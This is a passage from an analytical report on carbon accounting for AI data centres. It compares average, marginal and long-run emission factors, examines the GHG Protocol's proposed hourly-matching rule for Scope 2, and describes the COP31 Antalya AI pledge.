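| Grid average factor | 10,900 tonnes | −8,800 tonnes |
| Best signal chosen each day by a rule | 42,900 tonnes | 18,900 tonnes |
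| Best possible schedule | 65,400 tonnes | 36,400 tonnes |

Using the grid average to guide load changes again raised emissions at one site. But WattTime's marginal factor did slightly worse than the grid average at the northern site and achieved only 4% of the possible emissions reduction at the eastern one. These simulations used the same WattTime factor for both sites, so it couldn't reflect local congestion. A local marginal factor calculated inside the simulation reduced emissions more than the other single signals, but a data-centre operator couldn't calculate it without confidential market data.

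Prices worked best overall because a price near zero usually means the grid is curtailing wind or solar power. They were less useful when coal and gas cost about the same, since a low price then did not indicate which fuel would meet extra demand. On many summer days the researchers' rule therefore switched to WattTime's factor, which better distinguished coal hours from gas hours. The results support using a marginal factor for some decisions, but a commercially available factor may be a poor guide at a particular site.

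### Objections to marginal factors

Critics argue that nobody can check a marginal factor, because no meter can record what power plants would have done if demand had been different. Wiesner and Kao point out that even WattTime, which sells marginal data, says marginal emissions can't be measured directly and that it is hard to tell which model is most accurate.

Results can therefore depend heavily on the model, as they did when WattTime revised its treatment of curtailment. Coal is on the margin about half as often in PJM's published rate as in Shi and Yan's model, although both describe PJM's grid in the same months.

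Electricity Maps' *Guides and resources* explains that the company stopped offering marginal data in 2025 because of doubts about whether the data was accurate or verifiable. The page also quotes PJM's statement that it can't guarantee that its marginal data is accurate or fit for any purpose. Electricity Maps sells average data, so it has a commercial interest in this dispute, as WattTime does on the other side.

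Wiesner and Kao also describe an imaginary grid where a coal plant runs at night because it can't slow down quickly enough, leaving more power than customers need. A server could use the surplus without causing more coal to burn, but they say its marginal factor would be high because the coal plant is the marginal plant. This is a fair criticism of models that simply look up the marginal plant's emission rate, but not of the definition of a marginal factor. The plant's emissions wouldn't change, so a correctly calculated factor would be zero.

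The strongest case against using marginal factors in company accounts is that customers' reported emissions don't add up to what the power plants emitted, as on the small wind-and-gas grid at the start. If every customer on Gorka and colleagues' synthetic grid reported its electricity at the marginal factor, the reports would total 33.0 million tonnes, more than twice the plants' actual 15.8 million. Each customer would be treating its own consumption as the last addition to demand, which can't be true of all of them. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Scope 2 guidance forbids marginal factors in location-based accounts.

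Marginal accounts can be made to balance, but only by including more than customers. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*, a December 2025 study by two MIT researchers, does this for a simulated grid covering the western United States:

customers 419.1 − generators 146.6 − power lines 146.6 = 125.9 million tonnes

The result matches the emissions from the power plants. A wind farm gets a negative account because its output replaces fossil power, and so does a transmission line if expanding its capacity would cut emissions. If only customers reported, though, the total would still be more than three times the actual emissions.

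The adjusted marginal factor in Gorka and colleagues' test also balances, but following it didn't reduce emissions. The adjustment varies from hour to hour, so it can make the worse of two hours look like the better one. There may be no single factor that works well both for dividing up past emissions and for choosing when to use power. If companies schedule by marginal factors and report by average ones, some shifts that cut emissions will raise their reported emissions, which gives them a reason to schedule by average factors instead.

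### Eight data centres on the western grid

The December 2025 study is more favourable to local marginal factors than the PJM study. It simulated data centres in eight cities, from Seattle to Phoenix, on a grid with 1,493 nodes. As in Gorka and colleagues' test, each data centre could move up to 20% of its load to another hour of the day or another site. The researchers used the marginal factors to predict the saving, then simulated the grid again with the shifted loads.

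| Data centres | Size of each | Predicted saving | Actual saving | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, across the West | 100 MW | 4,168 tonnes | 3,833 tonnes | 92% |
| Eight, across the West | 200 MW | 7,731 tonnes | 6,860 tonnes | 89% |
| Three, in California | 100 MW | 1,292 tonnes | 1,151 tonnes | 89% |
| Three, in California | 200 MW | 2,299 tonnes | 1,971 tonnes | 86% |

Each site in the western simulation could move only 20 or 40 MW up or down from its normal load, much less than the shifts in the PJM headline result. On PJM, too, the marginal factor was usually accurate for small shifts. For a 50 MW increase, it was within 10% of the right answer in 88% to 93% of hours. As on PJM, accuracy in the western simulation declined with larger loads, falling by three percentage points when the data centres doubled in size.

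In Gorka and colleagues' study, data centres could shift about 4% of the grid's total load, a far larger share than in the western experiment. Local marginal factors predicted a saving of 0.33 million tonnes, but actual emissions fell by 0.16 million, about half as much.

The two studies also measure accuracy differently. The western results are annual totals, whereas Shi and Yan report errors for individual hours. In a separate test, the MIT researchers added a 200 MW load 1,000 times, each at a random node and hour. The total increase in emissions was 14% larger than predicted. For a load increase of the same size, Shi and Yan found errors above 10% in 24% to 37% of hours. Both findings can be right because overestimates and underestimates can offset each other in a total.

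In the PJM results also, 50 MW and 1 GW increases had nearly the same average emissions per kilowatt-hour in every month, so most of the hourly errors must cancel out over time. A marginal factor may therefore work well for estimating how a large, steady load changes annual emissions from existing power plants, even though it is unreliable for deciding whether to add a gigawatt at 9 a.m. or at noon.

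A 1 GW change in load is only about 1% of PJM's average demand, but it can still be too large for a marginal factor. Whether it is depends on the marginal plant's spare capacity, which was less than 50 MW in the January example. Shi and Yan suggest that grid operators publish separate factors for increases and decreases of 100 MW, 200 MW and so on up to 1 GW. Operators could calculate these with the software they already use for marginal rates. The new factors would solve the problem of size, but nobody could check them against a meter either.

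### Power plants that open or close

The marginal factors so far are all short-run factors, which treat the existing power plants as fixed. They suit a decision about electricity use this afternoon. But a new data centre may run for decades, so it needs a long-run factor that also accounts for plants that open, or stay open, because of its demand.

Data centres are already affecting decisions about building and closing power plants on PJM. The grid operator uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in future years. PJM's independent market monitor concluded that recent auctions weren't competitive, largely because of forecast demand from data centres, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*. Higher payments can encourage a developer to build a gas plant or an owner to postpone closing a coal plant.

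NREL, the US laboratory that publishes long-run factors, generally recommends them for estimating the full effect of a project that lasts more than several years. Chen and colleagues cite modelling in which short-run factors left out new renewable plants and so gave worse results over several years than average or long-run factors.

Analysts estimate a long-run factor by simulating the future grid with and without the extra demand, using a model that calculates which plants would be built and retired. *Workbooks for Cambium 2024 Data* (Gagnon, 2025) provides results of such modelling for 18 regions of the United States up to 2050. Users can enter a project's dates to get a single value for its lifetime.

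### A 100 MW data centre on PJM

A data centre on PJM that draws 100 MW all year uses 876,000 MWh. AEP Energy's *Bi-Annual Environmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) gives PJM's average for 2025 as 772.5 pounds of CO2 per MWh, or 350 g/kWh. This is further evidence that the 576 g/kWh in the Harvard group's 2024 preprint was too high.

The example uses short-run factors of 670 g/kWh, the midpoint of Shi and Yan's January and July averages, and 530 g/kWh, the rough equivalent for PJM's published rate. The long-run factors are illustrative and don't come from the Cambium workbook. Each assumes a different source of extra supply over the data centre's life, either combined-cycle gas (380 g/kWh), coal (900 g/kWh), or wind and solar (zero).

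| Factor | g/kWh | Emissions per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 2025 | 350 | 307,000 tonnes |
| Short-run, Shi and Yan's model | 670 | 587,000 tonnes |
| Short-run, based on PJM's published rate | 530 | 464,000 tonnes |
| Long-run: half new gas, half new wind and solar | 190 | 166,000 tonnes |
| Long-run: all new gas | 380 | 333,000 tonnes |
| Long-run: 60% new gas, 20% coal kept open, 20% new wind and solar | 408 | 357,000 tonnes |

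The short-run figures are the highest because today's spare capacity includes a lot of coal. The long-run figure would reach 670 g/kWh only if coal plants that would otherwise have closed supplied 56% of the extra electricity and new gas plants supplied the rest. That seems unlikely over several decades, although it could happen for the first few years if new plants take a long time to build.

The long-run factor could be above or below the average. If all the extra electricity comes from new gas, wind and solar plants, the long-run factor exceeds 350 g/kWh only when gas supplies more than 92% of it. An analyst studying a real project would replace the illustrative factors with the Cambium value for the project's region and dates.

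Long-run factors are even harder to verify than short-run ones because they depend on forecasts of fuel prices, construction and government policy. For example, a model that assumed the continuation of US tax credits that Congress cut back in 2025 will probably give a factor that is too low. A developer could reasonably test a project against several long-run scenarios. In the example, the resulting estimates range from 166,000 to 357,000 tonnes a year for the same electricity use.

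## The proposed hourly-matching rule of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol

Companies usually add up their emissions once a year, although a grid's carbon intensity can change severalfold within a day. In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol proposed that large companies match their clean-power purchases to their electricity use hour by hour. The rule would mainly affect market-based figures, such as the 94 g/kWh used in Google's estimate for a Gemini prompt. The rule is not in force, and the Protocol began to rework it in July 2026 because the proposal had little support, especially among companies.

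### What the present guidance requires

Companies that follow the Protocol's 2015 Scope 2 Guidance must report a location-based figure for their purchased electricity, and those with access to contracts or certificates must also report a market-based figure. Thousands of organisations have used the guidance, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026).

The guidance sets quality criteria for certificates. Under Criterion 4, generation should be "as close as possible" in time to the consumption, which companies generally take to mean the same year. Under Criterion 5, the certificate should come from the same market as the consumption, and a market can be as large as the United States. A data centre in Virginia can therefore use certificates from a wind farm in Texas, although the Texas grid has only weak links to the rest of the country.

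### What the Protocol proposed

A working group of about 45 experts spent two years on the revision. The GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation* (2025) keeps both accounting methods but makes each stricter.

Under the new Criterion 4, a certificate would have to come from the same hour as the electricity use it covers. Most certificates don't record the hour, so a company could combine an annual certificate with hourly meter data from the power plant or, if that isn't available, with a public profile of typical generation in the region. A company without hourly data on its consumption could use a load profile, which estimates how a year's use was spread over the hours. The simplest profile spreads the total evenly over the year's 8,760 hours. This suits a data centre that runs steadily, but it would put two-thirds of the consumption in the wrong hours for an office that uses power only from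 nine to five.

Criterion 5 would require deliverability, meaning that the plant could plausibly supply the company's site over the grid. In Australia, Brazil and Europe, the plant and the site would normally have to be in the same electricity price zone. A company could use a plant outside its zone if prices showed spare transmission capacity between the two grids, or if its contracts showed physical delivery. The Texas wind farm would probably fail this test for a data centre in Virginia.

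The proposal also changes the factor for electricity that no certificate covers. Companies would have to use the residual mix, which excludes the clean power that others have claimed. Where nobody publishes a residual mix, they would have to use a fossil factor instead of the grid average. In the earlier example of a small wind-and-gas grid, a data centre had bought most of the wind power, and the other customers can now report 160 g/kWh. Under the proposal, they would have to report 320 g/kWh with a residual mix, or 400 g/kWh without one. At 400 g/kWh, their 50 MWh would come to 20 tonnes, more than the 16 tonnes that the whole grid emitted. The fallback therefore exaggerates emissions, but it would give customers a reason to press for a published residual mix.

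Customers sometimes share the cost of clean power, as when a utility owns a nuclear plant and pays for it through all its customers' bills. The Protocol calls this power standard supply service, and under the proposed rule no customer could claim more than a proportional share of it.

For location-based accounts, companies would have to choose the most precise emission factor available. A local factor takes priority over a national one, even if the local factor is annual and the national one is hourly. For the same area, companies would choose hourly factors over monthly or annual ones, and factors that include imported electricity over those that don't. Companies should not use national averages in countries with several separate grids, such as the United States, Canada and China. The US average of 341 g/kWh, a common default for AI services, would therefore no longer be acceptable for a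 data centre's own Scope 2 accounts.

Under the proposal, companies would only have to use emission factors that are free, public and from a credible source, so they wouldn't need to buy hourly data from a commercial vendor. If a company has hourly meter readings but the best free factor is annual, it could calculate the whole year's emissions at once.

### Who would be exempt

The Protocol offered four options for exempting companies from hourly matching, based on electricity use in a region, company size, either criterion, or both. It left the threshold for electricity use blank. If the threshold were 50 GWh a year, a company that used 30 GWh in each of three regions would be exempt in all three, despite using 90 GWh in total. A data centre drawing 100 MW all year would use 876 GWh, far above that threshold.

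An exempt company could keep matching monthly or annually, but its certificates would still have to meet the deliverability test. The Protocol also proposed a phase-in over several years and a "legacy clause" to keep existing long-term contracts eligible.

### A two-hour example

Suppose a grid supplies 150 MWh in a sunny hour at 100 g/kWh and 100 MWh in an evening hour at 500 g/kWh. It emits 15 tonnes in the first hour and 50 in the second, so the average over both hours is:

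65 tonnes ÷ 250 MWh = 260 g/kWh

A data centre uses 10 MWh in each of two hours. At the average factor of 260 g/kWh, its 20 MWh cause 5.2 tonnes of emissions. With hourly factors, the total is 6 tonnes, or 300 g/kWh, with 1 tonne from the clean hour and 5 from the other. The average factor is too low for this data centre because the grid sells more power in the clean hour, while the data centre uses the same amount in both.

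Now suppose the data centre buys certificates for 20 MWh of solar power, all from the sunny hour. Annual matching would combine both hours, so the certificates would cover all of the data centre's electricity use. Under hourly matching, only 10 MWh of the certificates count, and the 10 MWh used in the evening is still calculated at 500 g/kWh.

| Accounting | Location-based | Market-based, with solar certificates |
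|---|---|---|
| Both hours together | 5.2 tonnes | 0 tonnes |
| Hour by hour | 6.0 tonnes | 5.0 tonnes |

(The 5 tonnes assume that nobody else has claimed clean power in the evening. Otherwise the residual mix would be dirtier than 500 g/kWh.)

Under hourly matching, the solar certificates cover half of the data centre's electricity but only a sixth of its emissions, because the grid was already clean in the hour they cover. Half as many certificates, for 10 MWh of evening wind, would cut the market-based figure by 5 tonnes instead of 1. Supporters of the rule want to create this incentive.

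### The size of the annual error

In the example, hourly accounting raises the location-based figure by 15% and the market-based figure from zero to 5 tonnes. It is likely to affect the two figures just as unevenly for real data centres.

For a constant load, the location-based error depends on how demand and carbon intensity vary together:

annual average ÷ average for a constant load = 1 + r × demand variation × carbon variation

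Each variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and r is the correlation between demand and carbon intensity, from −1 to 1. In the example, demand varies by 20%, carbon intensity varies by 67% and r is −1, which gives 0.87, the same as 260 ÷ 300. If carbon intensity varied by only 25% and demand still varied by 20%, the error could not exceed 5% in either direction. On a grid where demand peaks when carbon intensity is high, the annual average would be too high for a data centre instead of too low.

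The error can be larger when a data centre moves work between hours. If the data centre in the example used 15 MWh in the sunny hour and 5 MWh in the evening, its hourly figure would fall to 4 tonnes, while the annual method would still give 5.2. Solyx's simulated year is consistent with this, although it used marginal factors. Choosing regions hour by hour cut emissions far more than choosing them by annual averages.

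The Protocol justifies finer location-based factors by saying that annual averages over broad regions "may misstate" emissions and that hourly factors can materially change the result "in some systems". It gives no typical size for the error, so this is weak support for a requirement on every reporter. For a data centre with steady demand, using the correct area probably matters more than using the correct hour, so it was sensible to put area first in the ranking of factors.

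Hourly location-based figures still use average factors, so a data centre that shifts its load to follow them can lower its reported emissions without lowering the grid's, as in Gorka and colleagues' simulation. Some respondents to the consultation doubted that rewarding companies for shifting load would do much for the climate.

The market-based error is much larger. A 100 MW data centre uses 2,400 MWh a day. Suppose it buys 2,400 MWh a day from solar farms that produce evenly for ten hours each day. The farms would generate 240 MWh an hour, but the data centre could use only 100 MWh of that, so hourly matching would cover 1,000 MWh a day, or 42% of its consumption. On PJM, at the 2025 average of 350 g/kWh, generating the rest would emit about 179,000 tonnes a year. Under annual matching, the company would report zero emissions. Adding wind farms or batteries would narrow the gap, and weaker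 winter sunshine would widen it.

Few large companies buy only solar power, but a small mismatch would still raise their market-based factors a lot. In North America, Alphabet's location-based factor for 2025 was 363 g/kWh, and its market-based factor was 24 g/kWh. If hourly matching left another 10% of its electricity there uncovered, the market-based factor would rise by about 36 g/kWh, to 60. For Meta, the same 10% would raise the factor from 0.07 to about 32 g/kWh. Both calculations use the location-based average for the uncovered power. Using a residual mix would give higher results.

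### Two theories of how purchases cut emissions

The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Minutes from the GHG Protocol board that oversees the revision (*Independent Standard Board*, 2026) describe two "theories of change" behind the responses.

The "Three Pillars" theory is that clean power should be generated close to when and where it is used, and should come from additional capacity. Buyers would then have to pay for clean electricity where and when it is scarce. A certificate for a winter evening would cost more than one for a summer noon, and the higher price would help finance batteries, nuclear plants or wind farms that can supply power then.

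Supporters of the "Market Expansion" theory want simple rules so that as many companies as possible buy clean power. They favor annual matching, with wide geographical limits or none. They think a large market with simple rules brings more money into renewable energy than a strict one with few buyers.

The large AI companies are split. Google, which has long tracked its clean energy by the hour, is expanding its use of time-stamped certificates, according to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026). Decarbon reports that Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric and others warned the Protocol in a letter that tougher rules would slow companies' move to clean energy. The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit concerned with the internet's energy use, supported finer location-based factors in its response to the *Greenhouse Gas Protocol Scope 2 Public Consultation Survey* (2026) because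 the present ones can be far from "the reality on the grid". Academics and non-profits as a whole were split on hourly matching but more favourable to deliverability.

Other critics of hourly matching want to count the emissions that a clean project avoids, wherever it is. Suppose a company with a data centre in California can pay for 100 MWh of solar power either there or in a coal-heavy region elsewhere. At noon in spring, California may already be curtailing solar power, so the extra 100 MWh might avoid no emissions. In the other region, it could displace coal power at 900 g/kWh and avoid 90 tonnes of emissions. If certificates must be hourly and deliverable, the company gets credit only for the Californian project.

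Simmons (2026), in *Making RECs Matter Again*, makes this case for Ever.green, a company that sells certificates from projects chosen to "make dirty grids cleaner". Simmons writes for WattTime, Ever.green's partner, which sells the marginal data needed to choose such projects, so this is partly advertising. But the argument is sound as advice on where to spend money.

It works less well for calculating a company's own emissions. The 90-tonne figure depends on a marginal factor that nobody can check against a meter, and on the assumption that the solar farm wouldn't otherwise exist. The Californian data centre would still run on gas at night. The GHG Protocol plans to have companies report avoided emissions separately from Scope 2, and consulted on methods for this at the same time. A company could then take credit for the coal-region project without subtracting the avoided emissions from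 its data centre's emissions.

Here is how the approaches compare:

| Approach | Time | Place | New plant required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 guidance | Usually the same year | Same market, often a whole country | No |
| October 2025 proposal | Same hour, with exemptions | Deliverable region | No |
| Three Pillars | Close to the time of use | Close to the place of use | Yes |
| Market Expansion | Same year | Wide limits or none | No |
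| Avoided emissions | When the project generates | Anywhere | Needed for the credit to be real |

The October proposal lacks the third pillar, a requirement that the clean power come from new projects. A company could match every hour of its consumption with certificates from a decades-old dam, as long as the dam was in the right region and its output wasn't already part of the standard supply. Such certificates might become more valuable, because a dam with a reservoir can generate on winter evenings, when solar panels can't. Some respondents therefore wanted to limit claims to newer projects. Without that limit, hourly matching makes market-based accounts more realistic but doesn't ensure that purchases add clean power.

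### Cost, data and investment

Companies' main objections were practical. Respondents expected to spend more on data collection, software, staff and audits, even for the location-based changes. Companies told a UK advisory committee that the benefits of those changes wouldn't justify the cost, according to the committee's response, which was published by the FRC, the country's accounting regulator. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), which represents American company secretaries and lawyers, urged the Protocol to consider the reporting burden.

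Supporters reply that most companies would be exempt from hourly matching and that nobody would have to buy emission factors. The cost could still be out of proportion to the benefit for a chain with thousands of small shops in many countries. But cost is a weak objection for AI data centres. Their operators already know how much power they use from minute to minute, and multiplying power use by an emission factor for each of the 8,760 hours in a year would cost little for a company that builds gigawatt campuses.

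The lack of hourly data is a more serious problem, and respondents doubted that certificate registries and utilities could supply the records in time. Supporters pointed out that hourly matching already works in a growing number of markets, and the proposal allows estimated profiles elsewhere. But these profiles rely on assumptions that may not hold for a particular plant. A regional solar profile can't show that one farm was shut down for repairs, so a company could claim power from that farm for an hour when it produced none.

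Demand for hourly records is growing even without the Protocol's rule. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which approves companies' climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour (Wright, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*, 2026). This requirement is milder than the Protocol's proposal because a company can disclose a poor match without losing its certificates. In June 2026 the Climate Group, a non-profit, launched a coalition of companies to demonstrate round-the-clock carbon-free power (BusinessGreen, *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition*, 2026).

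The disagreement about investment is the hardest to settle. What matters is the amount of new clean power that purchases bring about:

new clean power = purchases × share of purchases that lead to new plants

If hourly matching cut purchases by 60%, the share that led to new plants would have to rise 2.5-fold to add the same amount of new generation. That could happen if the lost purchases were mostly cheap certificates from old plants, of the kind Microsoft stopped buying in 2025, but not if companies gave up long-term contracts for new wind and solar farms. A consultation collects opinions, so it can't show how far purchases would fall or what share would lead to new plants.

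The available evidence is only suggestive. Google tracks its power by the hour and still signs large contracts for new clean energy, so hourly accounting doesn't stop a rich and determined buyer. Smaller companies might behave differently. Simmons reports record issuance and use of international certificates in 2025, which shows that the present market attracts buyers but not how many new plants have been built because of it. Bjørn and colleagues' work on corporate targets suggests that cheap certificates lead to few new plants.

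The legacy clause would protect investments that companies have already made. *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback* (Nellissery and Todea, 2026) reports that it had almost universal support. But a company with many old contracts could report much lower emissions than a newcomer with the same electricity use, possibly for years.

### Where the revision stands

The GHG Protocol reported low support in its consultation for both hourly matching and deliverability, especially among companies and industry groups. These two groups and consultants sent 62% of all responses, while non-profits and academics sent 13%, so the overall result mostly reflects the views of those who would have to do the reporting. The Protocol had stressed in advance that the consultation was not a vote.

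The GHG Protocol still changed course. On 14 July 2026 its board discussed two separate market-based metrics, one for each theory, with different requirements and different claims. In an informal poll, a supermajority supported developing the idea. The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both metrics, could choose between them, or would have to report only the first. On 29 July the GHG Protocol announced that the working group would develop "multiple market-based method reporting approaches".

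Reporting two metrics could end the deadlock and let readers see how much of a company's clean power matches its actual use. But companies will advertise the lower number, and if the stricter metric is optional, many may never publish it.

The timetable has slipped by about a year. The GHG Protocol had planned a second consultation in 2026 and a final standard in 2027, but it now intends to merge its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ESG Dive reports that a consultation draft is due in the second quarter of 2027, and the GHG Protocol's *Summary of SC Meeting* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2028 for publication. As of December 2026, the 2015 guidance still applies, and the accounting firm KPMG advises companies to keep using the current standards.

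### Disclosure laws that rely on the Protocol

The Protocol is a private standard, but many reporting laws build on it. The law firm Linklaters lists the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, the UK's Streamlined Energy and Carbon Reporting rules and California's climate disclosure laws. It also lists IFRS S2, an international standard for climate disclosures to investors, which has legal force only where a country adopts it.

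A new Scope 2 rule wouldn't become part of all these laws automatically or at the same time. IFRS S2, for example, cites the 2004 edition of the Protocol's Corporate Standard and requires a location-based Scope 2 figure along with information about energy contracts. Hourly matching might not affect a company that reported only under IFRS S2 until that standard or a national law changed. Some respondents worried that the proposed location-based factors would conflict with laws that require less precise ones.

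For AI developers that rent their computing and class it as Scope 3, the hourly rule would apply only to the cloud company's emissions accounts. The developer's customers would notice it only if the cloud company passed on its new emission factors.

### The COP31 pledge on AI

Governments addressed the electricity use of AI data centres at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye. According to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the UN agency for digital technology, it and the Turkish presidency launched a pledge on 16 November 2026 with an initial group of governments, companies and other organisations. The pledge is voluntary and creates no new obligations.

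COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* asks its signatories to power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, manage AI responsibly throughout its life cycle, support the assessment and reporting of its environmental effects, and fund AI for climate action. Its examples include supplying data centres with a larger share of zero- and low-emission energy. Countries can also choose further commitments in an annex, including to "progressively request" that AI providers disclose energy and environmental data and to progressively require AI infrastructure to run on zero- and low-emission energy.

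The pledge's four actions don't define when a data centre counts as running on clean power. The data centre in the two-hour example, with its 20 MWh of solar certificates, could claim 100% clean power under annual matching and 50% under hourly matching. A country that selects the second commitment will have to choose a matching method before it can enforce that commitment.

Signatories are to review their collective progress at each UN climate conference until 2030, starting with COP32. When the Turkish presidency released the text in October, the World Resources Institute, which co-founded the GHG Protocol, had already called for accountability in *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026). Disclosure by AI providers would be the most useful part for outside estimators, particularly if it covered electricity use and location, because anyone could then apply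 their own hourly or annual factor.
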